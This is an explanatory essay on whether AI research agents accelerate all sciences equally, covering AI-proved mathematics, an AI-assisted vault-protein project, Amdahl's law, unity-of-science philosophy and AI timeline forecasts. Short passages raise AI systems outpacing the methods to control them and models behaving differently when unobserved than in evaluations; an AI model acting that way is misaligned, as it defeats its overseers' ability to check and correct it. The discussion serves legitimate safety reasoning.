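# Would AI Research Agents Speed Up All Sciences Equally, Alignment Research Included?

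## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI research agents are computer systems that carry out several steps of scientific research by themselves. Most run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agent may search the literature, propose an idea, run an experiment or write a proof, and report the results. By the end of 2026, such systems had changed some sciences far more than others.

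Mathematics changed the most. Within a few months, AI systems solved dozens of open problems, some alone and some with human help. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used internal versions of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A formal version of the proof appeared the same day in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) puts that version at 17 million lines. Biologists and chemists have seen no comparable change. In September 2026, Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery and experimental biology had not sped up nearly as much.

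This gap could be temporary. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so one would expect a new research tool to prove useful there first and in the laboratory sciences later, once robots and data catch up. The gap could also last, because a cell culture grows at its own pace whoever designed the experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a machine can test a candidate answer in mathematics or program search immediately and almost for free, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. That contrast fits both readings. Some slow tests may become quick, though James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories so far handle mostly some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Other tests seem likely to stay slow, since finding out directly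 whether a drug is still safe after ten years takes ten years.

The answer matters for AI as well as for medicine, because research agents also work on AI. Some of this research makes AI systems more powerful, and some tries to keep them under control. If agents speed up the first kind much more than the second, the systems could become too powerful for the available methods to control.

### What a research agent does

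*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines an agent as a system that, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. This excludes a chatbot that answers one question at a time while a scientist directs the work. It includes a program that only generates ideas, although "research agent" more usefully means a system that links several stages.

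In November 2026, Anthropic announced a project on vault particles in *Investigating vault particles with Claude*. The project is a good case to follow from question to checked result. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein shells. A typical human cell probably holds about 10,000 of them, and four decades after their discovery nobody knows what they do. Human vaults consist of 78 copies of a single protein. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them carry genes for related proteins, but nobody had shown that those proteins assemble into vaults, according to the project's preprint, *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, by Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues. Anthropic's researchers set out to learn whether they do.

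*Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how Claude and the researchers divided the work. Claude first searched a database of about 15 billion predicted proteins. It found relatives of the vault protein in 29 phyla of bacteria and 4 of archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), though in fewer than 1% of sequenced species. The researchers then picked 44 candidates. Claude helped them design the DNA that would make laboratory bacteria produce each protein, and helped them improve the procedure for purifying the particles. Purification usually takes about three days. The new procedure used size-exclusion chromatography, in which particles of different sizes pass through a column at different speeds. Claude suggested loading the contents of the broken cells straight onto the column. Getting from cells to a sample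 ready for the microscope then took about 90 minutes.

Eight of the proteins formed vaults according to the preprint, or seven according to 凤凰网. The team mapped the vaults' structure with cryo-electron microscopy, which freezes particles and combines many images of them into a three-dimensional map. Several Claude agents ran the image-processing software while researchers guided them. This work produced a first complete model after 34 hours and the final map about a week later. The best-studied particle, from a virus protein called L05, has 96 copies of its protein and encloses about 25% more space than a human vault. Athukoralage and colleagues also lengthened the L05 protein by adding more of the repeated segments that form the vault's wall. This produced larger vaults, as expected if those segments set the wall's length.

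The project took less than four months. The timings come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. People chose the question, picked the candidates and guided the image analysis. The function of vaults is still unclear, but the result does not depend on trusting Claude's output, because the particles are visible under the microscope.

Other systems have worked with less human direction. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a set of agents that searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The agents identified ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use that nobody had proposed for this disease. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) describes the Qiushi Discovery Engine, which ran its own optics experiments. In one open-ended study, it made 3,242 calls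 to a language model and 1,242 calls to tools, and proposed and then confirmed a physical mechanism that could be used in optical computing. Such cases are still rare. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, most of them for computing research, and found none from the language-model era that had both a closed loop of hypothesis and test and outside validation of its results.

### Three things that acceleration can mean

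People who talk about AI accelerating science may mean that scientists produce more, that a given project takes less time, or that a field as a whole learns faster. These don't necessarily happen together.

Output is the easiest to count. A group with good agents can produce more papers, proofs or hypotheses per month. In October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in its 372 papers "if and when" they understood them. Much of the papers' value to the field therefore still depended on people absorbing them, or on AI systems doing that work too. In the laboratory sciences, the delay is in testing ideas. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, said that AI saved them nearly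 seven hours a week, and many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Time per project depends on the steps that AI leaves alone. Suppose AI makes half the work of a project instantaneous and does nothing for the other half. The project then goes twice as fast, and no further improvement in that AI will push it past two. More generally, if AI makes a share p of the original time s times shorter, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

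1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes that the steps follow one another and that the plan stays the same. The second assumption often fails, because making a step much faster can make it sensible to attempt something that nobody would have tried before. In the vault project, the new purification procedure saves three days out of several months for a single protein, which hardly matters. But purifying all 44 candidates one after another would take 132 days by the old method, longer than the entire project lasted, and 66 hours by the new one.

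Progress of a field, meaning growth in what its members can explain, predict or do, matters most and is the hardest to measure. A field can publish more papers without making more progress. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) analysed some 41 million papers in six natural sciences, and its title gives the main finding. Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, a radio report on that research, says that the benefit to whole fields may be much smaller than the benefit to individuals. However, most of the papers predate research agents, and the analysis leaves out mathematics and computer science, so it is better evidence that paper counts can mislead than it is of what the tools of 2026 do. Another reason for caution is that experimental validation is still expensive and slow, according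 to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Scientists often assume that if AI speeds up research tasks, it will speed up their whole field. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academic users of ChatGPT. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. The paper warns that speeding up some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks stay slow.

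The speed-up of a field is how many times faster it makes progress with AI than it would have without it. If a field achieves in one year what would otherwise have taken five, its speed-up is five. Because the definition compares each field with itself, it doesn't require a common unit for measuring theorems against vaccines. Nobody can observe the same field in the same year without AI, so any figure for the speed-up is an estimate. Members of a field may also disagree about what to count. For example, a pharmacologist who counts promising molecules will get a larger speed-up than one who counts approved drugs.

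The claim that AI would speed up all sciences evenly can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, every field has the same speed-up at the same time, and the evidence from mathematics and biology already counts against that. The looser reading, which is the one worth debating, allows a short lag before the slower field reaches the speed-up that the faster one had. But even a short lag can have lasting effects. If mathematics runs at ten times its old pace for two years while biology stays at its old pace, mathematics gains eighteen extra years' worth of ordinary progress, and biology does not make that up merely by reaching a factor of ten later. If the speed-up in mathematics instead doubles every year and biology follows one year behind, biology always has half the speed-up of mathematics, even with no obstacle specific to biology.

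### The unity of science

Philosophers have long asked whether research is the same kind of activity in every field. Versions of the thesis known as the unity of science hold that the sciences share one subject matter, one language or theory, or one method. Opponents hold that the sciences differ irreducibly in their objects, laws or methods.

Unity of subject matter means that everything the sciences study is physical. A bacterium or a bank is made entirely of what physicists study. One can accept this and still think that biology and economics need their own concepts.

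Unity of language or theory is a stronger claim. In the first half of the twentieth century, the philosopher Otto Neurath led a movement to give all the sciences a common language. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam went further in 1958. They arranged the objects of science in levels, from social groups down through living things, cells, molecules and atoms to elementary particles, and proposed as a working hypothesis that scientists could eventually explain each level by the laws of the one below. Jerry Fodor replied in 1974 with an example from economics. Coins, shells and ledger entries can all serve as money, so a law about money will not correspond to any single law of physics, even though each payment is a physical event. Nancy Cartwright later questioned whether the laws of physics hold everywhere, and described the world's laws as a patchwork.

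Unity of method is the claim that all sciences share one method of inquiry. In a textbook version, a scientist in any field forms a hypothesis, derives predictions from it, tests them and revises the hypothesis. Paul Feyerabend rejected this view in *Against Method* (1975), arguing that for every rule philosophers had proposed, scientists had made important advances by breaking it. John Dupré, who also defended disunity, thought that the sciences resemble one another only loosely, as members of a family do.

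For a machine that does research, unity of method matters most. An agent cannot work out which experiment to run from the fact that cells are physical. Unity of theory would help a great deal if an agent could easily calculate from chemistry what a drug does in the liver and skip the trial, but nobody can do that calculation for a whole organ. Even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned largely from structures that laboratories had already measured rather than deriving them from basic physics. If inquiry is a single skill, an agent that becomes good at it in mathematics has already learned much of what it needs to be good at chemistry, but if each field has its own methods, the agent has to learn them one by one.

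Unity of method would make an agent equally skilled in every field, but not equally fast. The same cycle of guess and test may take seconds with a proof checker and months with mice.

### Tacit knowledge

The textbook picture of method leaves out a further obstacle. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, he noted that a person can recognize a friend's face among a thousand strangers without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that science depends on this kind of knowledge, and that apprentices acquire it by working beside people who have it.

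Tacit knowledge, broadly, is knowledge that practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot. A technician who knows that a certain reagent goes bad in summer may never have mentioned it in print, but could explain it if asked. The feel for when a preparation looks wrong may be impossible to describe. Language models learn mainly from text, so they may lack either kind of knowledge, and Ding and colleagues cite critics who list missing laboratory knowledge among the reasons present agents are not fit for autonomous discovery. In the vault project, however, Claude suggested loading broken cells straight onto the column, a shortcut one might expect from an experienced laboratory worker.

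### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on checking whether they do. On its *Research* page, Anthropic describes its alignment team's job as understanding the risks of AI models and developing ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". A typical project might test whether a model behaves as well when it has no sign of being watched as it does during an evaluation. Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply, for instance through a better training method or a design that needs fewer computer chips.

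The border between alignment and capabilities research is blurred. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a more useful product, and researchers in both fields write similar code and experiment on similar models. The two fields are about as close in subject matter and tools as any two in science, but agents may still speed them up unequally because alignment results may be harder to check. A capabilities researcher can often tell from a test score whether a change worked. An alignment researcher sometimes can too, but may also have to judge whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to untested situations, and reasonable experts may disagree about that. Timing matters more here than it does between mathematics and biology. While a cure that comes two years late still helps later patients, a method for controlling a powerful AI system has to be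 ready before people rely on that system.

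## The view that research is one general skill

The most hopeful interpretation of 2026 is that mathematics was the first science to speed up and the others will follow, because research is one skill that people apply to different subjects. On this view, an agent that does good research in mathematics would need only the literature and instruments of chemistry to do good research there too.

People who hold this view accept that experiments are slow, but reply that making them faster is also research. A good enough agent might design one experiment that settles what used to take ten, or find a quick measurement that predicts the result of a slow one. Claude's purification shortcut in the vault project is a small example. If research skill is general, it includes skill at removing the delays in a particular field, so the gap between mathematics and biology should shrink as agents improve.

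Philosophers supported this view with arguments about how the theories of different sciences fit together, and Herbert Simon and other early AI researchers supported it with arguments about how scientists think. The philosophers' arguments are more famous but less useful to a machine.

### From a common language to a common set of laws

Otto Neurath wanted the sciences to share a language so that their findings could be used together to make predictions. In one of his examples, predicting how far a forest fire will spread requires knowing about the weather, the trees and the people who will try to put it out. No single science covers all of these, and forecasters can combine what they know only if the terms of one field connect with those of another. Neurath didn't think this required a single set of laws. He distrusted schemes that arranged the sciences in a pyramid, and preferred the model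 of an encyclopedia, whose articles refer to one another without all following from the same axioms.

Rudolf Carnap, who belonged with Neurath to the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, proposed a way for the common language to work. In *Logical Foundations of the Unity of Science* (1938), he suggested tying every scientific term to words for the observable properties of ordinary things. For example, if a lump of sugar is placed in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This gives a test for "soluble" but not a full definition, because it doesn't settle whether a lump that never touches water is soluble. Carnap thought science already had a common language in this sense, but not common laws, because biologists could not derive their laws from those of physics. He left open whether they ever would.

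Large language models have arguably delivered a good part of the shared scientific language Neurath wanted. The same model can read papers on fungi and fluid flow and use both in one answer, which few specialists can do. A shared language lets an agent enter every field, but it doesn't give the agent results that nobody has obtained yet.

Deriving one science from another would do more. Ernest Nagel described what this takes in *The Structure of Science* (1961). The difficulty is that two theories often use different words. The mechanics of molecules has no term for temperature, so nobody can derive a law about temperature from it without an extra statement that connects the two vocabularies. Philosophers call such a statement a bridge law. The usual example is a gas of N molecules in a container of volume V. Mechanics gives the pressure P that the molecules exert on the walls:

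PV = (2/3)NE,

where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. The bridge law is E = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting it gives PV = NkT, the ideal gas law, whose main parts experimenters had found long before anyone could explain them. Even here the fit is only approximate, because real molecules take up room and attract one another. Still, this was a real success for reduction, and Fodor, in *Special Sciences*, counted the molecular theory of heat as evidence for the programme he was arguing against.

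Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, proposed to repeat such successes at every level, from particles to social groups. On their account, one theory reduces another if it explains everything observed that the other explains, at least as systematically. The reducing theory can be more complicated, as long as it explains enough more to make up for that. They were most interested in cases where the reducing theory describes the parts of the things the other theory describes, as when the chemistry of molecules explains the behaviour of cells.

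Such reductions can be chained together. If cell biology explains psychology and chemistry explains cell biology, then chemistry explains psychology, even if nobody writes out the full derivation. This let Oppenheim and Putnam answer the complaint that atomic physics obviously cannot explain human behaviour. They agreed that it would be "fantastic" to expect a direct explanation, but thought it quite reasonable to expect one in steps, through neurons, biochemistry and atoms.

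They offered this as a bet based on the evidence, which was good at the lower levels and weak at the highest. Watson and Crick's model of DNA, then five years old, explained how cells could copy genetic information. For the brain, they cited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's networks of idealized neurons, which are ancestors of the neural networks in today's AI. They admitted that reduction had not got very far with human societies, where their best example was economics, which explains markets by the choices of individuals.

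### What shared physics would give an agent

Even if Oppenheim and Putnam were right about everything, an agent would still have most of its work left to do. They themselves called it "hopelessly impractical" to derive one person's behaviour from elementary particles. Sober (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, points out that when reductionists say physics can explain everything, they mean "can in principle".

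A calculation that is possible in principle can be far out of reach in practice. A full description of n of the simplest quantum objects, which have only two basic states each, generally requires 2ⁿ numbers. That is 1,024 numbers for ten objects and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A typical protein has thousands of atoms. Chemists therefore use approximations, some of them very good, and AI is helping to improve them. But somebody still has to find out where each approximation fails, usually by measuring something.

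A second problem would remain even with more computing power. An agent can use physical laws to work out what follows from a given starting point, but it also needs to know the starting point. Physics allows a vast number of possible immune systems, and evolution happened to produce the ones we have. To predict what a drug will do in a patient, an agent would need to know a great deal about the patient's cells, and it can learn that only from biological data.

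So the unity of subject matter does not imply that the sciences will speed up together. The hopeful view doesn't depend on it either. If biology had laws that nobody could derive from physics, a general researcher could still discover them by studying organisms. The view depends instead on unity of method, which Oppenheim and Putnam mentioned only to set aside. They described it as the claim that all empirical sciences use the same standards of explanation and evidence. That claim is still slightly too weak to support the hopeful view, because a particle physicist and an archaeologist might agree completely on what makes evidence good and still need quite different abilities to get it.

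### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI, made the stronger claim more specific. He disagreed with philosophers such as Karl Popper, who had held that scientists can use logic to test an idea but not to come up with one. Simon and Allen Newell had described ordinary problem-solving as a search for a sequence of allowed moves that leads from a starting point to a goal. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so the solver uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to pick the promising ones. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow argued that scientists make discoveries in the same way. In their view, Kepler and Krebs had better heuristics and more knowledge than other people, but no special faculty. If this is right, it should be possible to write a program that makes discoveries.

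Langley's program BACON, which he began developing in the 1970s, searches for laws in tables of numbers. It relies mainly on a few heuristics. If a quantity stays constant, BACON proposes that as a law. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. It treats each new ratio or product as another column of data and applies the same rules again.

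Those rules lead to Kepler's third law of planetary motion as follows. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the number of years the planet takes to orbit it.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

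A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Kepler announced this law in 1619. Later versions of BACON recovered other laws of physics and chemistry, including Ohm's law, with much the same heuristics. We would expect this breadth if discovery were a single skill.

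In *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that BACON started after the hard part was done. The programmers gave BACON two clean columns of relevant numbers, but Kepler had no such table when he started. He had observations of where planets appeared in the sky, and he needed a Sun-centred picture of the planets to turn them into distances. He also had to suspect that distance and period were worth comparing, out of the many things he could have compared, including many others he did consider.

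Simon had some evidence for his view. In an experiment published in 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people Kepler's data without saying what the numbers meant. Four of them found the law, and the heuristics they used looked a lot like BACON's. This is decent evidence that BACON searches roughly as people do, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the participants, like BACON, were given the two relevant columns of data.

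Deepak Kulkarni and Simon's later program, KEKADA (1988), retraced the work by which the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered how the body makes urea. It proposed experiments and changed course when a result was surprising, but people had to supply the results. It needed some rules that would serve in almost any science and others that were specific to biochemistry. Simon's approach therefore allows a moderate position, on which the search is general but much of what guides it is specific to a field.

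The critics' point has weakened somewhat since then. Language models can read a field's literature and suggest which quantities matter, and BACON could do neither. The Qiushi Discovery Engine found its own mechanism in optics, though people still chose the question in the vault project. It is unclear how much of the hard part agents can now do, and the answer may well differ between fields.

### Artificial scientists and artificial polymaths

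If discovery is a search, a fully automatic scientist needs a definition of what it is searching for. The search for Kepler's law has a simple sign of success, a number that stays constant, but most research has no such simple sign. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose turning the aims of good scientists, such as curiosity, novelty and understanding, into quantities a computer can calculate. They want the definitions to apply to both humans and machines, ideally in any field.

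Surprise is the clearest example. One measure, Bayesian surprise, is the amount by which an observation changes one's beliefs. If h stands for a hypothesis and d for the new data, it is

Σ p(h|d) log₂ [p(h|d) / p(h)],

summed over all the hypotheses, where p(h) is the probability of h before the data and p(h|d) the probability after. A scientist who thinks two theories equally likely, and then sees a result that makes one of them 90% likely, has a surprise of about 0.53 bits. Static on a screen gives none. Any particular pattern of static is very improbable, but it doesn't change anyone's mind about anything. An agent could use this measure to choose experiments in astronomy or in zoology. However, somebody first has to list the hypotheses and say how likely each one is, which is close to what BACON's critics said the programmers had done for it.

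The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design quantum experiments, and his collaborators built this idea into an algorithm, Theseus, which represents each experiment as a simple graph and removes everything unnecessary. When Theseus found a way to produce a certain kind of quantum entanglement, the physicists saw at once why it worked and extended it to more complex systems. For gravitational-wave detectors, their AI found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing ones, but after half a year of study the physicists still could not see the general idea behind them. Such designs may be useful, but without the general idea, researchers have little to apply to other problems.

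Krenn and Champion do not claim that the common aims they are looking for exist. In one project, more than a hundred research group leaders rated over four thousand AI-generated research ideas, but the researchers still cannot say what makes an idea interesting. They list as an open question whether scientific interest depends on the field. If it does, an artificial scientist would need a different sense of what is worth doing in each science, much as human specialists do.

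Language models learn about nature mostly from what people have written. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes a single model that also learns directly from telescopes, medical scanners, sensors and simulations across all the natural sciences. Ho is a physicist who founded Polymathic AI, a nonprofit collaboration of more than forty scientists. Every instrument has its own format, but Ho argues that there are only a few basic types of data underneath, such as time series, grids in one to three dimensions and networks. Engineers could find a good way to encode each type, attach notes on how the instrument works, and train one model on all of it.

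Data about oceans could help a model study stars because the same equations of fluid flow apply to both. Ho reports early tests in which training on one kind of fluid improved a model's performance on another. Shared physics helps here without anyone having to derive anything, because the model can reuse patterns it has already learned. This should work best between fields that share a lot of mathematics. It is much less clear what a model could learn from ocean currents about which patients will respond to an antidepressant.

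Ho is also cautious about how evenly the benefits would be spread. Ho expects the largest gains will probably come in areas where researchers must search a huge number of possibilities. Ho thinks knowledge from one field can improve work in another, but concedes that nobody has a rigorous measure of how much. So even a successful polymath might speed up materials science much more than ecology.

The economics writer Noah Smith has a simpler reason for optimism that doesn't depend on any theory of discovery. In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), he argues that science has been short of scientists. Training more people helps only up to a point, because the most able tend to go into research first. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the growth of American research has lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%. AI removes this limit because anyone with more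 chips can run more agents. Agents can also take in a whole literature quickly, while human scientists need decades of education and may reach the frontier of their field after their most original years.

These advantages would help every science, and they are probably the best reason to expect some speed-up everywhere. But they concern only one ingredient of research, so the gain would depend on what each field lacks. A million agents could transform a field that is short of ideas or of people to analyse data, but in a field short of patients for clinical trials, they would mostly add to the treatments waiting to be tested. Smith describes the results so far in drug development and other areas as "very minor, preliminary efforts", and bases the forecast on what should happen when the supply of researchers grows. Another essay in Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, *Superintelligence is already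 here, today*, suggests that AI's great advantage over people lies in speed and memory rather than in taste, judgement or intuition. If so, fields that depend on judgement would probably gain less.

### Forecasts that assume breadth

Several well-known forecasts assume that progress in one field will spread to the rest. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects a few from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speed-up in fields with many slow experiments.

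The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Together, the two forecasts suggest roughly even odds that AI will go from outdoing humans at AI companies' research to outdoing them at nearly everything else within about a year.

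The evidence behind these forecasts is much narrower. It starts from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. The group's earlier forecasts relied on programming. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from that factor and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. Going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast counts as one doubling, because the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.

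None of these measurements comes from a hospital or a chemistry laboratory. They are good evidence about how soon AI might automate AI research, but extending that forecast to virtually all tasks needs a further argument. Research may be one general skill, in which case a system better than any human at AI research would already have most of the skills of a good biologist. Alternatively, superhuman AI researchers could quickly build specialized systems for every other field. This would not require research to be one skill, but those systems would need data from each field, and somebody would have to collect the data that do not yet exist.

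In the same month, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. His inference from mathematics to other fields is reasonable if mathematicians and other scientists use the same skill, but much weaker if mathematics advanced first because a computer can check a proof.

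The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosive improvement in AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. On that schedule, the uneven period could last well over ten years, with agents doing most of the work in some sciences while people and their instruments still limit the pace of others.

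## The view that each field is a separate craft

The opposing view is that research consists of many separate crafts, and that an agent that has mastered one still has to learn the others. On this view, mathematics sped up first because it happened to suit AI agents, and biology won't necessarily follow just because it is also a science.

Some philosophers argued for disunity from how the world is arranged, and others from what they saw scientists doing. They mostly wrote before research agents existed and were thinking about human scientists, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to machines.

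### Why economics is not a branch of physics

Jerry Fodor subtitled his 1974 paper "the disunity of science as a working hypothesis", reversing Oppenheim and Putnam's earlier title. He agreed with them that every event is physical, but denied that the categories of economics or psychology match categories in physics. Without such matches, nobody can write the bridge laws needed to reduce those fields to physics.

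Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. To reduce this law to physics, someone would have to complete the sentence "something is a monetary exchange if and only if it is..." in physical terms. But Fodor pointed out that shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques have nothing interesting in common physically. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that many different physical arrangements can realize the same higher-level property.

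A reductionist could define monetary exchange by listing its physical forms, such as handing over beads, handing over a bill, or signing one's name. Fodor replied that the list would have to include every possible form of money, because a law must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. He also thought that even a complete list would not give a law of physics. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but it is not a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. A physical version of Gresham's law would combine a great many unrelated laws in this way.

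Fodor didn't claim to have proved his case. He thought a neat physical category might turn out to match money exactly, but that this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". In *The Plurality of Science* (1981), the philosopher Patrick Suppes made a similar point about computers. A machine built from vacuum tubes and one built from semiconductors can run the same program, so we can learn little about what the program does from the physics of the parts.

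If Fodor is right, an agent with a perfect knowledge of physics would still have to learn economics by studying economies. Even a single field may be several sciences. Ruth Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, argues that if very different mechanisms can realize the same psychological property, no single science can cover them all, and the psychologies of humans, apes and robots must be separate sciences. Similarly, in medicine, a treatment that works in mice often fails in people, even though doctors use the same name for the disease in both.

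### Many classifications and local laws

John Dupré argued that a thing can belong to many real, overlapping kinds, a position he called "promiscuous realism" in *Metaphysical Disorder and Scientific Disunity*. He noted that he was a human, a primate, a male and a philosophy professor, and saw no reason to pick one of these as the kind he really belonged to. Which grouping to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, a doctor may group bacteria by the drugs that kill them, while an evolutionary biologist groups them by ancestry. Both groupings are real, and each can support its own line of research. Dupré concluded that there is no reason to expect all such lines of research to meet in one grand theory.

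Dupré saw that he couldn't disprove the unity of science by pointing out how different the sciences are today, because most of them might just be immature. So he attacked the belief that makes unity seem inevitable, that a complete account of particles would determine everything else. He argued that physicists' very precise predictions about a few particles at a time don't establish this, just as being able to predict what will happen to a rabbit in a small enclosure with a hungry fox doesn't show that precise laws govern the Amazon rainforest.

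In *Promiscuous Realism*, Robert Wilson objects that Dupré relies on disputes about what a biological species is, and that biologists could adopt one concept that combines the rival ones. Even if they did, doctors would probably still want to know which drug kills an infection.

Nancy Cartwright's version of disunity concerns laws. She argues in *Nomological Machines and the Laws They Produce* (1999) that a law of nature holds only where a stable arrangement of parts, in a stable environment, produces regular behaviour. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. A planet and the Sun form a natural one. The Sun attracts the planet with a force

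F = GMm/r²,

where M and m are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If nothing else interferes, the planet follows an ellipse, as Kepler found. Other planets do interfere, so real orbits depart slightly from ellipses. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers went looking for another planet and found Neptune. Physicists usually tell this story as a triumph for a universal law. Cartwright tells it as the discovery that the machine had a part missing from its description.

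Few such machines occur in nature, so scientists build most of them in laboratories, with a good deal of shielding. Outside the laboratory, people often manage without exact laws. In The Philosophers' Magazine's interview *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, Cartwright gives the example of using a magnet to retrieve a pin. Nobody has an exact model of that pin and magnet, but we reasonably expect the magnet to attract the pin, and sometimes it retrieves it.

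Cartwright's view bears on Simon's picture of discovery as search. BACON could find Kepler's third law partly because the solar system is unusually well shielded from outside influences. If she is right, much of an experimenter's skill goes into making a situation regular enough to have a law. Her view also gives a reason to worry when an agent finds a regularity in a dish of cells and recommends a treatment for patients, whose bodies are not shielded in this way. McArthur (2006), in *Contra Cartwright*, replies that one can explain why different theories suit different domains without giving up fundamental laws. That may well be true, but the agent would still need a trial if nobody could apply those laws to a whole patient.

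### Different ways of working

Suppes thought that the sciences were growing apart in language and method too. His daughter, a PhD student in neurophysiology, gave him a subscription to a journal meant to explain the field, and after several attempts he decided that only people in neighbouring disciplines could follow it. He found experimental papers much harder to read than theoretical ones, and he thought that experts in one discipline generally cannot read another's handbooks of experimental method, even within physics. He granted that all the sciences share elementary mathematics and some statistics, but he thought that these describe only a little of how any particular science works.

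Even theoretical physics, the field closest to mathematics, may be a different craft. In *A Pluralistic View of Foundations of Science* (1995), Suppes wrote that mathematicians prove theorems, whereas theoretical physicists do a calculation, bring in a physical principle, do another calculation, and end with something plausible that falls well short of a proof. He thought the physicists' essential skill is knowing which assumptions and facts to draw on. If he is right, an agent's success with proofs in 2026 is weaker evidence about its ability in theoretical physics than one might expect from the equations the two fields share.

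Ian Hacking drew the boundaries differently, by style of scientific thinking. In *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers* (2002), he took six styles from the historian A. C. Crombie: mathematical postulation, experiment, building models by analogy, classification, statistics, and reconstructing how things developed over time. Hacking added a laboratory style, which he dated to about the time Robert Boyle built his air pump. Researchers working in this style build an apparatus to create the thing they study, so they need a theory of the apparatus as well as of the thing. Danziger notes, in a review of a volume to which Hacking contributed, that each style has its own standards of objectivity.

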